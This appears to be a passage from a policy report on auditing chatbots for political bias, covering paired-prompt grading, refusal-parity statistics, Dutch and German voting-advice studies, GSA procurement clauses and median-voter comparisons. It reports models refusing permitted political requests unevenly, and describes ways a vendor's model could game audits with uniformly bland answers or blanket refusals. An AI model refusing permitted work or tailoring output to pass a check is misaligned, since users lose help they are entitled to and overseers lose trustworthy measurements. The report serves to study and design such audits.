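κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Anthropic reports 0.76 between its two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With raw agreement of 92 per cent, the second figure implies that chance alone would have produced about 82 per cent, and that the two graders closed only a little over half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Anthropic calls this moderate, and recommends the human figure as a better comparison than the raw percentages.

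Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among people. Language models learn from similar texts, so two of them may agree because they share a political lean and make the same mistakes. Human graders may disagree because conservatives and liberals find different essays persuasive. An auditor could recruit graders from both parties and compare the model's verdicts with each group's separately. A model grader that agreed with Democrats in 90 per cent of cases and with Republicans in 75 per cent would be unsuitable, even if its verdicts were consistent.

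The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic read the disputed pairs and found two patterns. In some, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the task, for example by saying that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. In others, both answers were helpful, but one had clearly better evidence, depth or structure. GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs when Sonnet 4.5 failed them.

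Llama 4's score is low partly because the grader was strict. Both graders applied the same written criteria but weighted the parts differently. A contract that required a score of, say, 90 per cent would need to name the grader and its exact version, or a vendor could choose a lenient one.

### OpenAI's test of single answers

OpenAI did not use the comparison. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: emotionally charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one to a country "being invaded".

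A grader, in this case GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, reads one answer at a time and looks for five kinds of bias:

- user invalidation, which means dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for instance by putting the user's own words in scare quotes;
- user escalation, which means taking up the user's stance and amplifying it;
- personal political expression, or presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
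- asymmetric coverage, or giving one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not requested only one;
- political refusal, or declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader then gives the answer an overall score from 0, for no bias, to 1. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount, mostly as personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation.

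OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses showed signs of political bias. Bias could still be common among political answers, because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and code, where political bias could hardly arise. If one response in 1,000 were political, for example, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased.

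OpenAI set the standard behind the scores itself. It wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity called for in its published Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It then used these answers to refine the grader's instructions and check the grader's scores. Even the reference answers do not score zero, so a buyer would have to compare a model's score with the reference answers' scores to know whether 0.1 is good.

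The two companies' tests can give different results for the same model. A chatbot that tells all users they are right could pass a paired-prompt test, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for escalation. Another chatbot might give conservatives and liberals equally balanced accounts of gun control, but make the conservatives' account thorough and the liberals' only adequate. OpenAI's grader might not mark down either answer, and someone would have to compare the two to notice the difference. If the Model Spec's idea of a balanced answer leaned one way, a model could also follow it perfectly and score very well on OpenAI's test. A paired-prompt test is less exposed to this problem because it compares the model's answers with each other.

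### Who decides that two requests match

OpenAI compared the two sides in one respect, by averaging scores for each slant. Strongly charged liberal questions pulled its models further from objectivity than strongly charged conservative ones did. The difference may come from the models, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. Nobody can tell which without a way to check whether the questions were equally charged.

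Every paired-prompt test requires someone to decide that two requests are mirror images, and that judgment can easily be wrong. OpenAI's mild questions on immigration, for example, don't mirror each other. The liberal one is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming over the southern border, and the conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. A fair model would answer the first with an account of other people's motives and the second with a list of costs. OpenAI never intended these questions as a pair, and its method doesn't need them to match. But a grader that compared the two answers for evidence and depth would probably find a gap caused by the questions.

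Requests can also perform the same task and still differ in how extreme they are. "Argue that the country should abolish immigration enforcement" and "argue that it should hire more border agents" are both requests for an argument, but few Democrats hold the first position, while most Republicans hold the second. A model might well write a more hesitant essay for the first because the position is unusual. Nor is it obvious what the opposite of a party's policy is. The mirror image of the Democrats' healthcare plan could be the Republicans' plan or just the case against the Democrats' plan, and the second is usually easier to write. (Where the evidence itself favours one side, even perfectly matched requests may deserve unequal answers, which is a separate problem.)

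Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in terms that people on that side would recognise and support. An auditor could hold the prompts to the same standard by having Democrats approve the wording of the Democratic requests and Republicans approve the wording of the Republican ones. A mixed panel would then rate how extreme each position was without knowing which requests were paired, and the auditor would keep only pairs with similar ratings. Having each side approve its requests is safer than having it write them, since a party that wanted a model to fail could submit badly worded ones. Small changes in wording can still affect the answers, so the auditor would need to average the results over several versions of each request.

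The prompt pairs in Anthropic's test are public, so anyone can at least inspect them and raise objections. An agency that relies on a vendor's private pairs has to trust the vendor's claim that the prompts in each pair match.

### More than two parties

A pair can cover only two sides. In American politics, this leaves out Libertarians, Greens and everyone whose views don't follow party lines. In a country with many parties in parliament, it would leave out most of them.

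The number of paired comparisons grows quickly with the number of parties. With k parties, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs for each topic and task. Two parties make one pair, but fifteen make 105, so a test the size of Anthropic's would grow from 1,350 comparisons to 141,750. An auditor could avoid this by scoring each answer separately and measuring the gap between the best-served and worst-served parties, which takes only fifteen scores per topic and task. However, graders are likely to find it harder to give an essay an absolute mark than to say which of two is better.

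Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots on voting advice, a task that arguably has a correct answer. Dutch voters have long used two websites, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which match their views on about 30 questions to the parties' positions. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, the authority used the websites' statements to construct 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat, and asked for the top three parties for each profile. It then checked whether the chatbots recommended the party each profile was built to fit.

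In *AP warns* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that chatbots giving voting advice put either the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right party, or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases. For one chatbot the figure was above 80 per cent. The parliament elected in 2023 had fifteen parties, so with equal numbers of profiles for each, a perfect adviser would have put those two first only about 13 per cent of the time. The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB, even for profiles that matched those parties' views exactly. The authority's later report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which one party on each side draws in the profiles around it and the centre nearly disappears.

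Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the two winners' shares were 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. An auditor who compared only these two, the main parties of the right and left, would have found a gap of five percentage points and might have passed the chatbots. The bias was mainly against the other thirteen parties, which a comparison of two parties cannot detect.

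The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model picks whichever party on the user's side of the spectrum seems like a safe choice. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage.

A vendor could object that StemWijzer and Kieskompas are not neutral standards either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research showing that seemingly small choices about the questions, the weights and the measure of distance substantially changed the recommendations of Smartvote, a similar Swiss website. The objection is weaker for profiles that match a party exactly. The distance between such a voter and that party is zero whatever the measure or weights, so the party should come first unless another has identical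 positions. The vendor could still dispute the choice of questions and the treatment of voters who fall between parties.

A German study used real voters instead of constructed profiles. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and gave Gemini 3 Flash their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to them. They compared the party Gemini recommended with the one that a simple formula would choose:

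match with party j = −Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i from 1 to 11, zᵢⱼ is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and wᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter from 1 to 5. If a voter is at 8 on immigration and rates its importance at 5, a party at 10 loses 10 points from its match score with that voter. The highest possible score is zero.

Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70 per cent of voters. For a slim majority of voters, it recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and people with little formal education or interest in politics benefited most. But it recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Gemini could therefore pass an audit that averages results over voters but fail one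 that counts recommendations by party. A neutrality requirement seems to call for counting by party.

Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that three issues are a weak basis for choosing a party. But the formula used only the same three, so the small number of issues doesn't explain why Gemini's recommendations differed from the formula's so consistently in the AfD's favour.

### Cheap ways to pass

A chatbot can treat both sides equally badly by refusing both, as chatbot A did, or by giving both poor answers. Two dull essays are as "similarly helpful" as two excellent ones. A vendor worried about its score could train a model to answer every political request with four careful, generic paragraphs. The refusal measure wouldn't detect this, because the model would have complied, and the grader would find little difference between the two answers in each pair.

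The measure of opposing perspectives doesn't prevent this either, and may encourage it. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, but the top of the scale describes an answer so hedged that the reader can barely find its position. Such an answer may suit a citizen who wants to understand a dispute, but it doesn't help a speechwriter who needs the case for a tax cut.

The same weakness affects how a developer closes a gap between parties. Suppose a model's essays are rated 5 out of 5 for one party and 3 for the other. The developer can improve the weaker essays, which may take a lot of work, or make the better ones worse, and either change raises the balance score by the same amount.

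A minimum score, the remedy for chatbot A, would help here too, but the auditor has to decide where to set it. The model's own writing on nonpartisan subjects is a fair benchmark. The auditor could request essays for and against moving a town's market from Saturday to Sunday, have the grader mark them, and require the political essays to be about as good. A model that wrote vividly about the market and blandly about taxes would then fail, even if it treated the parties equally.

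The easiest way for a chatbot to pass an audit of its voting advice is to give none. The Dutch authority has urged developers to stop their chatbots from advising people how to vote, and it reported in February 2026 that the safeguards they had promised often didn't work. Van der Burgt compared requests for voting advice to questions about improvised weapons, which chatbots already decline to answer. But if chatbots declined every request for voting advice, they would no longer help voters with little interest in politics, who gained most from Gemini's advice in the German study.

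## Equal refusal rates

Refusal parity requires the gap between a chatbot's refusal rates for matching left-wing and right-wing requests to stay within a tolerance. It considers only refusal rates, so a chatbot that declines every request for voting advice treats all parties alike by this measure. Of the incidents in the preamble to Order 14319, refusal parity applies best to an AI model's refusal to celebrate white people's achievements.

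### Low rates and equal rates

Developers usually publish how often a model declines political requests overall. In its 2025 test, Anthropic found that Llama 4 Maverick declined 9 per cent of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 declined 5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 3 per cent and Grok 4 declined almost none. An overall rate of 5 per cent could mean 5 per cent on each side, or 10 per cent on one side and none on the other.

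If the auditor sends equal numbers of requests from each side, the gap between the two sides' refusal rates can't exceed twice the overall refusal rate. Grok 4 was therefore close to parity on these prompts, whichever requests it refused. Sonnet 4.5 could have had a gap of up to 6 percentage points, and Llama 4 a gap of up to 18.

According to its technical notes, Anthropic averages the two refusal scores in each pair, so the published number doesn't show which side's request the model declined. OpenAI called political refusals rare in its 2025 report but also didn't give rates by side. Both companies could calculate the gap between the two sides' refusal rates from answers they have already graded, so it would take them little work to give an agency that figure.

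A high overall refusal rate may also have little to do with politics. *PowerBench* (2026) compared 24 models on requests that would shift power and on a control set, and concluded that the level of refusal is "a property of the model". Refusal also depends on how the prompt is written. When *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to language models, Gemini declined 98 per cent of the brief German versions but only 13 per cent of those with full context. An auditor should therefore write requests the way the agency's staff would.

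### Refusals by the user's politics

The evidence is better on whether models decline some users more than others. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models a short biography of a user, followed by a question from a national election survey to answer on a five-point scale. They kept the questions the same and varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Three models declined conservative users clearly more often than liberal ones.

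| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user | Ideologically neutral user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |

Llama 3.1 declined neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so its gap came mostly from answering liberals more readily. Haiku 5.5 declined neutral users least and conservatives most, so stating any ideology made a refusal more likely. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined 2.4 and 5.4 per cent of the questions, with gaps of less than 5 points on every attribute. The other models declined less than 1 per cent.

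These figures don't measure refusal parity as defined above, because a conservative user can request a speech for a Democrat. The questions also asked for the model's own position, and OpenAI's standard discourages the model from taking one. Declining to rate abortion policy may be the right response, but a model that declines more often for conservatives than for liberals is not applying the standard equally. A benefits chatbot will seldom be asked for partisan essays, so a test that varies the user is probably more useful for it than one that varies the request.

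### What counts as a refusal

A model can withhold help without declining outright. It can deflect, for example by sending the user to an official website, or comply in part, for example by writing an outline when the user wanted a speech. It can also write the whole speech but add a warning that its claims are contested. Suppose an auditor sends a model 100 requests from each side and sorts the answers as follows.

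| Answer | Left-wing requests | Right-wing requests | Gap if this row and those above count as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 2 | 2 | 0 points |
| Deflection | 2 | 5 | 3 points |
| Partial compliance | 3 | 9 | 9 points |
| Full answer with a warning | 10 | 25 | 24 points |
| Full answer | 83 | 59 | |

The same 200 answers yield equal refusal rates or a 24-point gap, depending on the definition of refusal. Anthropic's grader places each answer on a scale from "literal compliance" to "unhelpful non-compliance" and ignores caveats, warnings and apologies. Under that rule, the 15 extra warnings on right-wing requests would not affect the refusal rate.

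Real results can also depend on how refusal is defined. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) studied how Chinese-developed models handle political requests. When the researchers counted only explicit refusals, the models' refusal rate was 18.4 points higher for requests about China than for other requests. When they also counted partial help as a failure to help, the gap grew to 32.3 points. The study's gap for requests involving collective action changed by only 3 points, so a broader definition doesn't always make much difference.

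Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a closer parallel. In the user-biography experiment, it refused conservative and liberal users at similar rates, but it often wrote an overview of the issue instead of giving the rating. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got no usable rating for 47 per cent of conservative users and 37 per cent of liberal ones, even after rerunning the questions. An auditor who counted those overviews as refusals would report a gap of 10 percentage points.

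Auditors have to judge whether an overview of both sides counts as a refusal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats refusals as missing answers in its main analysis. An alternative analysis scores them at the midpoint of the scale, because a user who reads an account of both sides presumably takes away the middle position. Under a viewpoint diversity test, the same overview might count as a good answer.

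OpenAI's definition has a different problem, because OpenAI's own Model Spec determines which refusals are valid. If every vendor used its own rules this way, a vendor whose rules forbade one side's requests could decline them all and report no political refusals.

The auditor should record every category separately for each side, and the contract should specify which categories count as refusals. Outright refusals and deflections are the natural choice, since neither gives the user any of what they asked for. Partial answers and warnings fit better in the party balance test.

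Graders must also apply the categories consistently. When Anthropic compared the overall refusal scores that different graders gave the tested models, the correlation was 0.91 between its two Claude graders and 0.82 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. But two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if one grader finds twice as many refusals as the other, and that difference could decide whether a model stays within a two-point tolerance.

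### How many requests an audit needs

Refusals are uncommon in most current models, so an auditor needs many requests to measure a gap between them. Suppose a model declines 3 per cent of left-wing requests and 5 per cent of right-wing ones. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. For independent requests, the number needed per side is about

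n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection. The second measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the gap in the denominator is squared, small gaps take many requests to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 4 per cent from one of 5 per cent would take about 6,700 requests per side.

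Matched pairs, which make the same request for each side of an issue, can reduce the number of prompts an audit needs. A model that declines to write an essay for a weapons ban will often decline to write one against it too, because the subject itself makes refusal more likely. Pairs in which the model declines both requests, or answers both, contain no information about which side it favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs in which the model answers one request and declines the other.

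Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs with these results:

| | Right-wing request answered | Right-wing request declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-wing request answered** | 473 | 12 |
| **Left-wing request declined** | 2 | 13 |

The model declined 15 left-wing requests (3 per cent) and 25 right-wing ones (5 per cent). In a test that treats the 1,000 requests as unrelated, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11 per cent of the time, so the auditor could not report a bias. McNemar's test uses only the 14 split pairs, in which the model declined one request but not the other. In 12 of them, it declined the right-wing request. If the model treated both sides alike, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and a result of 12 to 2 or more lopsided would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time, which makes it good evidence of a gap.

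With split pairs this rare, the auditor would need about 550 pairs for the same 80 per cent chance of detection. If refusals on the two sides were independent, the auditor would still need about 1,500.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. In the user-biography experiment, Haiku 5.5 declined 72 per cent of the questions on abortion but only 2.5 per cent of those on Ukraine. Nine abortion prompts therefore provide much less information than nine prompts on different subjects, and nine runs of one prompt provide even less. A common remedy is to estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related prompts. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested models on paired prompts about countries in political conflicts, did this for its main index by resampling whole prompt templates.

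*Poli-Bias* also shows why an auditor should report the share of split pairs, in which a model declines only one of the two prompts, as well as the refusal rate. GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-122B each declined between 20 and 22 per cent of the prompts outright, but their shares of split pairs were 3.8, 7.9 and 18 per cent respectively. A high share doesn't prove a political lean, since the split pairs may cancel out. A model that declined only the left-wing prompt on guns and only the right-wing prompt on abortion could have no gap between its left and right refusal rates, though users on both sides would have grounds for complaint.

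A vendor can also pass by testing very little if the rule fails only models with a statistically significant gap, because a small audit will rarely find one. If an auditor sent only 100 pairs, with split pairs as common as in the example, the margin of error would be roughly three points either way. Even a measured gap of zero would be consistent with a real gap of three points. A contract should therefore require the measured gap, plus or minus the margin of error, to stay within the tolerance, which makes the vendor responsible for collecting enough data.

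### Requests that a model should decline

Equal refusal rates are the wrong goal if one side's requests in the sample more often ask for something harmful or false. Suppose a model declines half of all harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones, whichever side they come from. An auditor collects 1,000 requests from each side, of which 100 are harmful on one side and 40 on the other. The model declines about 59 requests from the first side and 30 from the second. The refusal rates differ by about three percentage points, so the model fails an audit that allows a difference of two, even though politics played no part in its decisions. To pass, the developer would have to make the model help with more harmful requests or decline more harmless ones.

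The usual reply is that the auditor should match requests on harm before comparing refusal rates. In the example, the model declines 50 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones on each side, so the two sides have equal refusal rates within each group. Anthropic includes a similar condition in its ideal, under which a model should always engage with political requests that are not harmful.

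Matching requests by harm works only if the auditor can find an acceptable judge of harm, and people's views of harm are partly political. One user might ask for an essay arguing that schools should tell parents when a child changes pronouns, and another for a leaflet on how to film immigration officers at work. Some raters would call the essay dangerous to children, and others would call the leaflet dangerous to the officers. If the vendor does the rating, its safety judgments can bring its own politics into the test.

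A panel with members from both parties could rate the requests, and the auditor could keep only those that both groups consider harmless. This makes the test fairer but removes many of the most disputed requests, where a political lean is most likely to affect refusals. Reporting the disputed requests separately, with each group's ratings, would be better than leaving them out. A large gap in refusal rates on those requests would show an agency which side's idea of harm the model follows, though it would not prove bias.

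### Passing without helping

To stop a model from passing by declining everything, as chatbot A did, an agency can set a maximum refusal rate for harmless requests on each side, in addition to the tolerance for the gap between sides. It should also fail a model that declines too much, rather than leave it out of the results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* excluded four models from one of its tests because they declined more than a quarter of the questions. That is sensible in a study of political positions, but in procurement it would let vendors avoid the test.

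Replacing refusals with empty answers closes the gap too, so an agency needs the party balance test and its minimum score as well.

A vendor can also dilute the sample. If a model declines 20 right-wing requests and 2 left-wing ones in 100 contentious pairs, the gap is 18 points. Adding 1,900 pairs on subjects such as parking rules, which the model always answers, reduces the gap to 0.9 points. McNemar's test would still detect the bias because it uses only pairs in which the model declines one request and answers the other, but the model would pass under a contract that limited only the size of the gap. The agency should therefore choose the topics itself or require results for each topic.

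### GSA's ban on policy-based refusals

A government buyer may care more about avoiding refusals altogether than about equal refusal rates. The March 2026 draft of GSA's contract clause gave the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. It also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company supplying the AI. The draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", in the words of Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a law firm's article for contractors.

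This ban concerned the reason for a refusal, while refusal parity concerns how refusals are distributed. A model whose vendor's policy stops it from writing campaign material for anyone would pass refusal parity, but it would have breached the ban. If a model declined conservative requests more often because of an accident of training, not a policy, it would fail refusal parity and probably comply with the ban.

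Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that the meaning of "discretionary policies" was unclear, and that safety mechanisms are hard to separate from a model because developers build them in during training. GSA had partly anticipated this by stating that the ban did not require contractors to retrain a model or alter its weights. On that reading, the ban would mainly have covered things a vendor can switch off, such as filters and system prompts. But a refusal from a filter can look exactly like one from the weights, so an auditor who saw only the outputs could not have enforced the ban.

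GSA dropped the ban from its June draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The draft also limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract and, as Crowell & Moring noted, to the model's commercially available features. A vendor could therefore argue that the refusals in its commercial product are part of what the government is buying. Neither Will nor Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that the ban returned in the final clause.

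The final clause requires a contractor to notify the government within seven days of a change that materially increases output bias or reduces safety guardrails. A new model version with a much wider refusal gap would arguably qualify, but the contractor would know that the gap had widened only if it had measured refusals by political side in both versions.

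## Matching the median voter

Median-voter matching compares a model with the public, rather than comparing how the model treats two political sides. The idea comes from voting theory, where it works only under conditions that political opinion as a whole doesn't meet.

### One issue and five voters

The central result, published by the economist Duncan Black in 1948, is that under certain conditions no option can beat the median voter's favourite in a majority vote. Suppose five voters have to agree on an hourly minimum wage. Ann wants $7, Ben $10, Cara $12, Dan $15 and Eve $20, and each likes a figure less the further it is from their favourite. In a vote between $12 and $15, Ann and Ben side with Cara, and $12 wins three to two. In a vote between $12 and $10, Dan and Eve side with Cara, and $12 wins again. No other figure can beat $12, because Cara is the median voter and at least two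 others will always side with her.

Anthony Downs applied this to elections in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Two parties that care only about winning should both move towards the middle voter, because the party closer to that voter gets the majority. The median appeals to an auditor because no majority would prefer another position on the line. It is also hard to distort. If Eve demanded $100, the average of the five figures would rise from $12.80 to $28.80, but the median would still be $12.

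### Two issues and no middle

An audit covers many issues, and even with two there is usually no such winner. Suppose three voters must choose a package of two policies, one on public spending and one on immigration, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Each voter prefers whichever package is closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line.

| Voter | Ideal (spending, immigration) | Distance to P (5, 0) | Distance to Q (4, 1) | Distance to R (5, 3) |
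|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | (0, 0) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Gina | (10, 0) | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Hugh | (5, 9) | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |

Package P combines the median positions on each issue. But Fred and Hugh prefer Q to P, Gina and Hugh prefer R to Q, and Fred and Gina prefer P to R. Every package loses to another, so none is the middle in the sense that $12 was.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an exception would be unusual. One voter's ideal package can generally survive every majority vote only if the other voters pair off so that the two in each pair want to change it in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one voter's views can destroy this balance. In 1976 Richard McKelvey showed that, for voters like these three, if no package beats all the rest, whoever controls the order of the votes can lead the majority from any package to any other.

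An auditor can get round this in two ways, both imperfect. One is to take the median question by question, which always gives an answer but may produce a package like P that most voters would reject. The other is to place all positions on a single line from left to right. Stray and colleagues tested how well such a line fits their American participants' positions on 20 disputed issues. The main pattern was a divide between liberals and conservatives, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to it. A model could therefore be exactly in the middle of the line and still be far from most voters on the death penalty.

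### Comparing answers with opinion surveys

To find a model's position, an auditor can give it the questions that pollsters put to people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built an early test of this kind, OpinionQA. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to every answer option. They could then compare this spread of answers with the spread among Americans in general, or within any of 60 demographic groups. Their score is

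alignment = average over all questions of 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options and W is the average number of steps along the scale by which the model's answers would have to move to match the public's. A perfect match scores 1.

This score does not measure closeness to the median, although it may appear to. Suppose 30 per cent of the public choose the first of four options, 25 per cent the second, 20 per cent the third and 25 per cent the fourth. The median answer is the second. A model that always gives it scores 0.67. A model that picks the first option half the time and the fourth the other half scores 0.83, although it never gives the median answer.

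The results of Santurkar and colleagues may contain a real case of this. Ada, an early OpenAI model not trained on human feedback, matched every ideological group from "very conservative" to "very liberal" better than its much more capable successor text-davinci-003. This may simply be because Ada spread its answers widely, while text-davinci-003 tended to put nearly all its probability on one option, such as over 99 per cent on approval of Joe Biden. Ada probably had no better understanding of the public. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes research in which models' political answers could become statistically random once the researchers corrected for a preference for certain answer positions. An auditor who wants to know whether a model matches the median voter should compare the model's median answer with the public's.

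On most topics, the nine models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Training on human feedback moved them towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. These models are long obsolete, but the direction of the lean has persisted. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 1,540 Pew questions to six later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 that divided the parties most. A model midway between the parties would be closer to Democrats on about 50 per cent. But all six models leaned Republican when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

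Referendums allow a more direct comparison, because the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question is also the median voter's. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared eight models' answers with the outcomes of 48 Swiss federal votes held between 2021 and 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 98 per cent of them. Grok 4.20 did so in 60 per cent, mostly because it answered no on all but three proposals.

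GPT-5.4 may have memorised the results, since newspapers had reported most of them before its developer trained it. To test for this, the study looked separately at votes held after a model's release, which the model could not have memorised. Llama 4 Maverick's agreement fell from 75 per cent on earlier votes to 62.5 per cent on later ones. But there were only eight later votes, and one more match would have brought the figure back to 75 per cent, so the check is inconclusive.

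### Asking voters to rate the slant

The other method is to show people a model's answers and ask which side the answers favour. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, did this in 2025. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The questions included whether to abolish the death penalty and keep birthright citizenship. Raters saw two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them. The researchers asked them whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

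Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in those of seven. The models differed a good deal. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, where a negative score means a slant towards the Democrats, and raters saw that slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with six topics slanted towards the Democrats, three towards the Republicans and 21 towards neither.

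People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side, which researchers call the hostile media effect. This could explain why Republicans saw a left-wing slant in a neutral answer, but it can't account for the overall result, because Democrats also mostly saw a left-wing slant when the effect should have led them to see a right-wing one.

The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often. Raters saw less slant in these answers and thought they were better. Harrison reports that raters were also more willing to use the model that wrote them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

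Later results don't fully agree. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on a rerun with models released by late summer 2025, Hall reported that raters found Grok the most left-leaning and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left-wing slant. Even Democrats saw one in three of the five models shown. In 2026, Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of answers from newer models. They grouped the raters by position on each issue, not by party, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

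| Model | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Four of the five models still pleased liberals more than conservatives, but Grok had gone from the most slanted to the least. Its developer may have changed it, or approval may measure something different from slant. A dull answer that annoys both sides equally would also show no gap in approval.

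The Washington Post put most of the same topics to newer models in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that 80 per cent of the answers from ChatGPT's model contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent. A reporter, rather than a sample of voters, classified the answers, so these figures do not measure perceived slant in the earlier sense. The Post also limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second argument. Anthropic objected that this is not how most people use its products, and OpenAI could not replicate the results.

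Such a study should continue to hide the models' names from raters. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald et al., 2026) found that users' ratings of a model reflect their expectations more than its performance. Political expectations matter too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Messages describing ChatGPT as biased against the reader's party raised that belief in both groups, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. If raters knew a model's name, its vendor could fail the audit because of press coverage.

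### The case for using the median

The median's main advantage is that the vendor doesn't supply it. In a party balance test, the company being tested has so far mostly written the opposing requests and chosen the grader. The median comes from surveys of what Americans think about topics such as labour unions. Pew publishes its questions and results, so a vendor, a journalist or a member of Congress can repeat the comparison and should get nearly the same number.

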